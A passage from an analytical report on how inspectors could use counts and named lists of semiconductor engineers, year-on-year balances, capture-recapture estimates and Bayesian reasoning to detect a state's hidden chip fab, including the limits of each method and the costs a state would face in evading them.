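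Inspectors could recover some of the loss by looking at which engineers are missing and when they left. People who leave for ordinary reasons should be scattered across specialities and months, but a new fab needs several lithography, etching and integration leads at about the same time, and they may have worked together before. Inspectors should decide in advance which patterns count as suspicious, because any list of 50 missing people will contain some patterns by chance.

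The list itself is the main weakness. It would omit senior engineers who trained abroad or worked at a military institute, and it would become less complete as people were promoted. A state that knew the names could also leave all 1,000 in place and staff a hidden fab with their deputies. The fab would then have to start with its second choice for every senior post, which might be the list's most useful effect.

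### Comparing one year with the next

Errors that repeat every year cancel when inspectors compare successive balances. With σ as the standard error of one balance and ρ as the correlation between the errors of two:

standard error of the change = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If ρ is 0.99, the standard error falls from 19,100 to about 2,700 people, and the smallest detectable change is about 7,900. That is seven times better than a single balance, but still far too coarse to detect a change of 110 people.

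Better surveys could raise the correlation further, but errors in the year's flows do not cancel out. In the balance above, the numbers of newly experienced engineers and of departures have a combined standard error of about 1,900 people. Even with no other errors, inspectors could not detect a change smaller than about 5,500 people.

Growth in the declared industry is another source of error, and a state that wanted to move people unnoticed would do so in years of rapid expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT will add around 85,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026. At the working ratio, the new lines need almost 1,300 experienced engineers, so a 10 per cent error in estimating that one company's expansion is larger than the staff of the hidden fab. SMIC added about 50,000 12-inch wafers a month of capacity in 2025 and, according to TrendForce, will add about 40,000 in 2026.

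Comparisons over time work better inside one declared fab, where inspectors have lists of names. If 40 of a fab's 300 experienced engineers left within six months and none appeared at another employer, inspectors would notice without needing a national estimate. The state could avoid this by taking two or three people from each of 40 fabs, but it would then have to build a team from people who had never worked together and had learned different recipes.

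### Matching several lists

No single list of engineers is complete, but the overlap between two lists can indicate how many people are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If 60 per cent of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 60 per cent of the fish in the lake.

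With n₁ people on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated population is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one list contains 600 engineers named on chip patents and another contains 500 who have attended courses run by machine makers, with 300 people on both. The estimate is 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000. The two lists together name only 800 people, so another 200 are probably on neither. The standard error is:

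√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m³) ≈ 26

An error of 2.6 per cent would be far smaller than that of the national surveys, and the calculation does not require guessing the share of engineers or their experience. But it assumes, among other things, that the population does not change between the lists and that inspectors can recognise the same person on both. If they failed to match 15 of the 300 shared names, perhaps because of different spellings in Roman letters, the estimate would rise to 1,053 and they would be looking for 53 engineers who do not exist.

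The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Prominent engineers tend to file patents and attend courses. If this raised the overlap to 400, the estimate would fall to 750, below the true 1,000. If patent filers seldom attended courses and the overlap were only 200, the estimate would rise to 1,500. With a third list, inspectors could measure some of these links and correct for them.

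Adding more lists cannot correct for people whom a state deliberately keeps off all of them. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 ordinary engineers, another 110 have always worked in secret. They are not counted in n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate is still 1,000. It would also be 1,000 if there were 5,000 secret engineers. Capture-recapture estimates how many people the lists missed by chance, and it assumes that everyone had some chance of appearing, which the secret engineers did not.

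The result is just as unhelpful if the state takes 110 of the ordinary engineers at random and removes them from both lists. The lists would shrink to 534 and 445 names with an overlap of 267, and the estimate would be 890. The 110 engineers would be missing from the estimated pool as well as the list of known workers, so the balance would show no gap.

Old lists avoid the second problem if someone outside the state's control has kept a copy. Patents, foreign degrees and machine makers' training records are good candidates. If 110 people on last year's lists were missing from this year's, inspectors could ask where each had gone. This is another way of following named people rather than a form of capture-recapture, and it would still miss anyone who was never on a list.

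Inspectors could not do any of this with the published Chinese totals. Li's count for listed companies and the national total that Cao reports both omit individuals' names, so the overlap between them is unknown.

### Staying within the margin

A national balance cannot detect a hidden workforce of fewer than 31,000 people, so a state would need no special precautions to evade it. The state would take precautions against the checks on names and sites, and each precaution makes the fab worse, slower or easier to discover in another way.

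Keeping the fab small reduces the crew by only a few people, because much of the crew is needed whatever the fab's size. In the middle case, the smaller hidden fab produces only a fifth as much per engineer as the larger one, and its team learns more slowly.

Relying on less experienced people lowers the yield. With twice the defect density of the middle case, the fab would need almost three times as many wafers and machines to make the same number of chips. It might need 50 fewer experienced engineers but have to obtain dozens of extra machines, which inspectors can trace more easily than people.

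A state that moved 30 experienced engineers a year would need nearly four years to gather 110, and the first to arrive would have little to do until the rest came. This delay would hurt the state more if declared chip production kept growing than under a freeze.

Leaving the engineers on a declared fab's payroll is quicker, but it exposes the project to gate checks and depends on the colleagues who cover for them keeping quiet. Recruiting from abroad avoids taking people from declared fabs. But it involves foreign employers, visas and families, and journalists first learned the details of the Shenzhen lithography project from people who knew about it.

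### Adding workforce evidence to other signals

Inspectors would rarely judge a suspicion on workforce evidence alone. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking with power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. Bayes' rule shows how much a weak signal adds to such a mixture. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

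new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if there is a hidden fab ÷ chance of the signal if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it should not change anyone's estimate.

Suppose, using invented starting figures, that inspectors give a 2 per cent chance that a state has a hidden fab, or odds of about 0.02. They then learn that a group of lithography machines cannot be found at any declared fab. They expect this in 40 per cent of cases where a hidden fab exists and in 4 per cent where none does, because companies also lose track of machines or hoard them. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to about 0.2 and the probability to 17 per cent.

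An alarm from the national balance would leave the probability at 17 per cent, because its likelihood ratio is only 5.06 ÷ 5, or 1.01. An alarm from the list of 1,000 senior engineers would be much stronger evidence, even in the poor case where it sounds for only 29 per cent of hidden fabs. Its ratio of 29 ÷ 5, or 5.8, would raise the probability from 17 to 54 per cent, which is probably high enough to justify an inspection but not an accusation.

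If the list raised no alarm, the ratio would be 71 ÷ 95, or 0.75, and the probability would fall only to 13 per cent, because the check misses most hidden fabs.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signals are independent once inspectors know whether a hidden fab exists. Often they are not. A company preparing a large declared fab buys machines before it has room for them and moves senior people before it updates its records, so the missing machines and the missing names may have the same innocent cause. Suppose that, when machines are missing but there is no hidden fab, the chance of a workforce alarm is 15 per cent instead of 5. If the chance of an alarm stays at 29 per cent when there is a hidden fab, the ratio falls from 5.8 to 1.9, and the second signal raises the probability of a hidden fab only to 28 per cent.

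Inspectors can reduce the problem by checking the common cause directly. If the company's new fab is real, they can visit it and see whether the machines and people are there. Any that are missing are much stronger evidence of undeclared capacity, because the visit has ruled out the most likely innocent explanation.

Signals can also depend on each other because they come from the same source. The OECD notes that commercial databases have sometimes added new investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them. An analyst who found a suspected fab in a newspaper and then in such a database could be counting the same evidence twice. The same problem would arise if one informant described both the machines and the staff. Signals are more likely to be independent if different people collected them for different purposes, as with a machine maker's service records and an insurance office's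 list of contributors.

Equipment purchases will usually be a better starting point than headcounts. Lithography machines are easier to track than engineers, who can resign or retire, because each machine has a serial number and only a handful of companies make them. Once inspectors know that three machines are missing, they can narrow their search to people trained to run that model and ask where they work now. Total spending, however, would reveal a hidden fab no better than a national headcount would. Equipping a fab with 100 large machines, at an assumed average of $5 million each, would cost $500 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $159 billion that SEMI expects the world to spend on chipmaking equipment in 2026.
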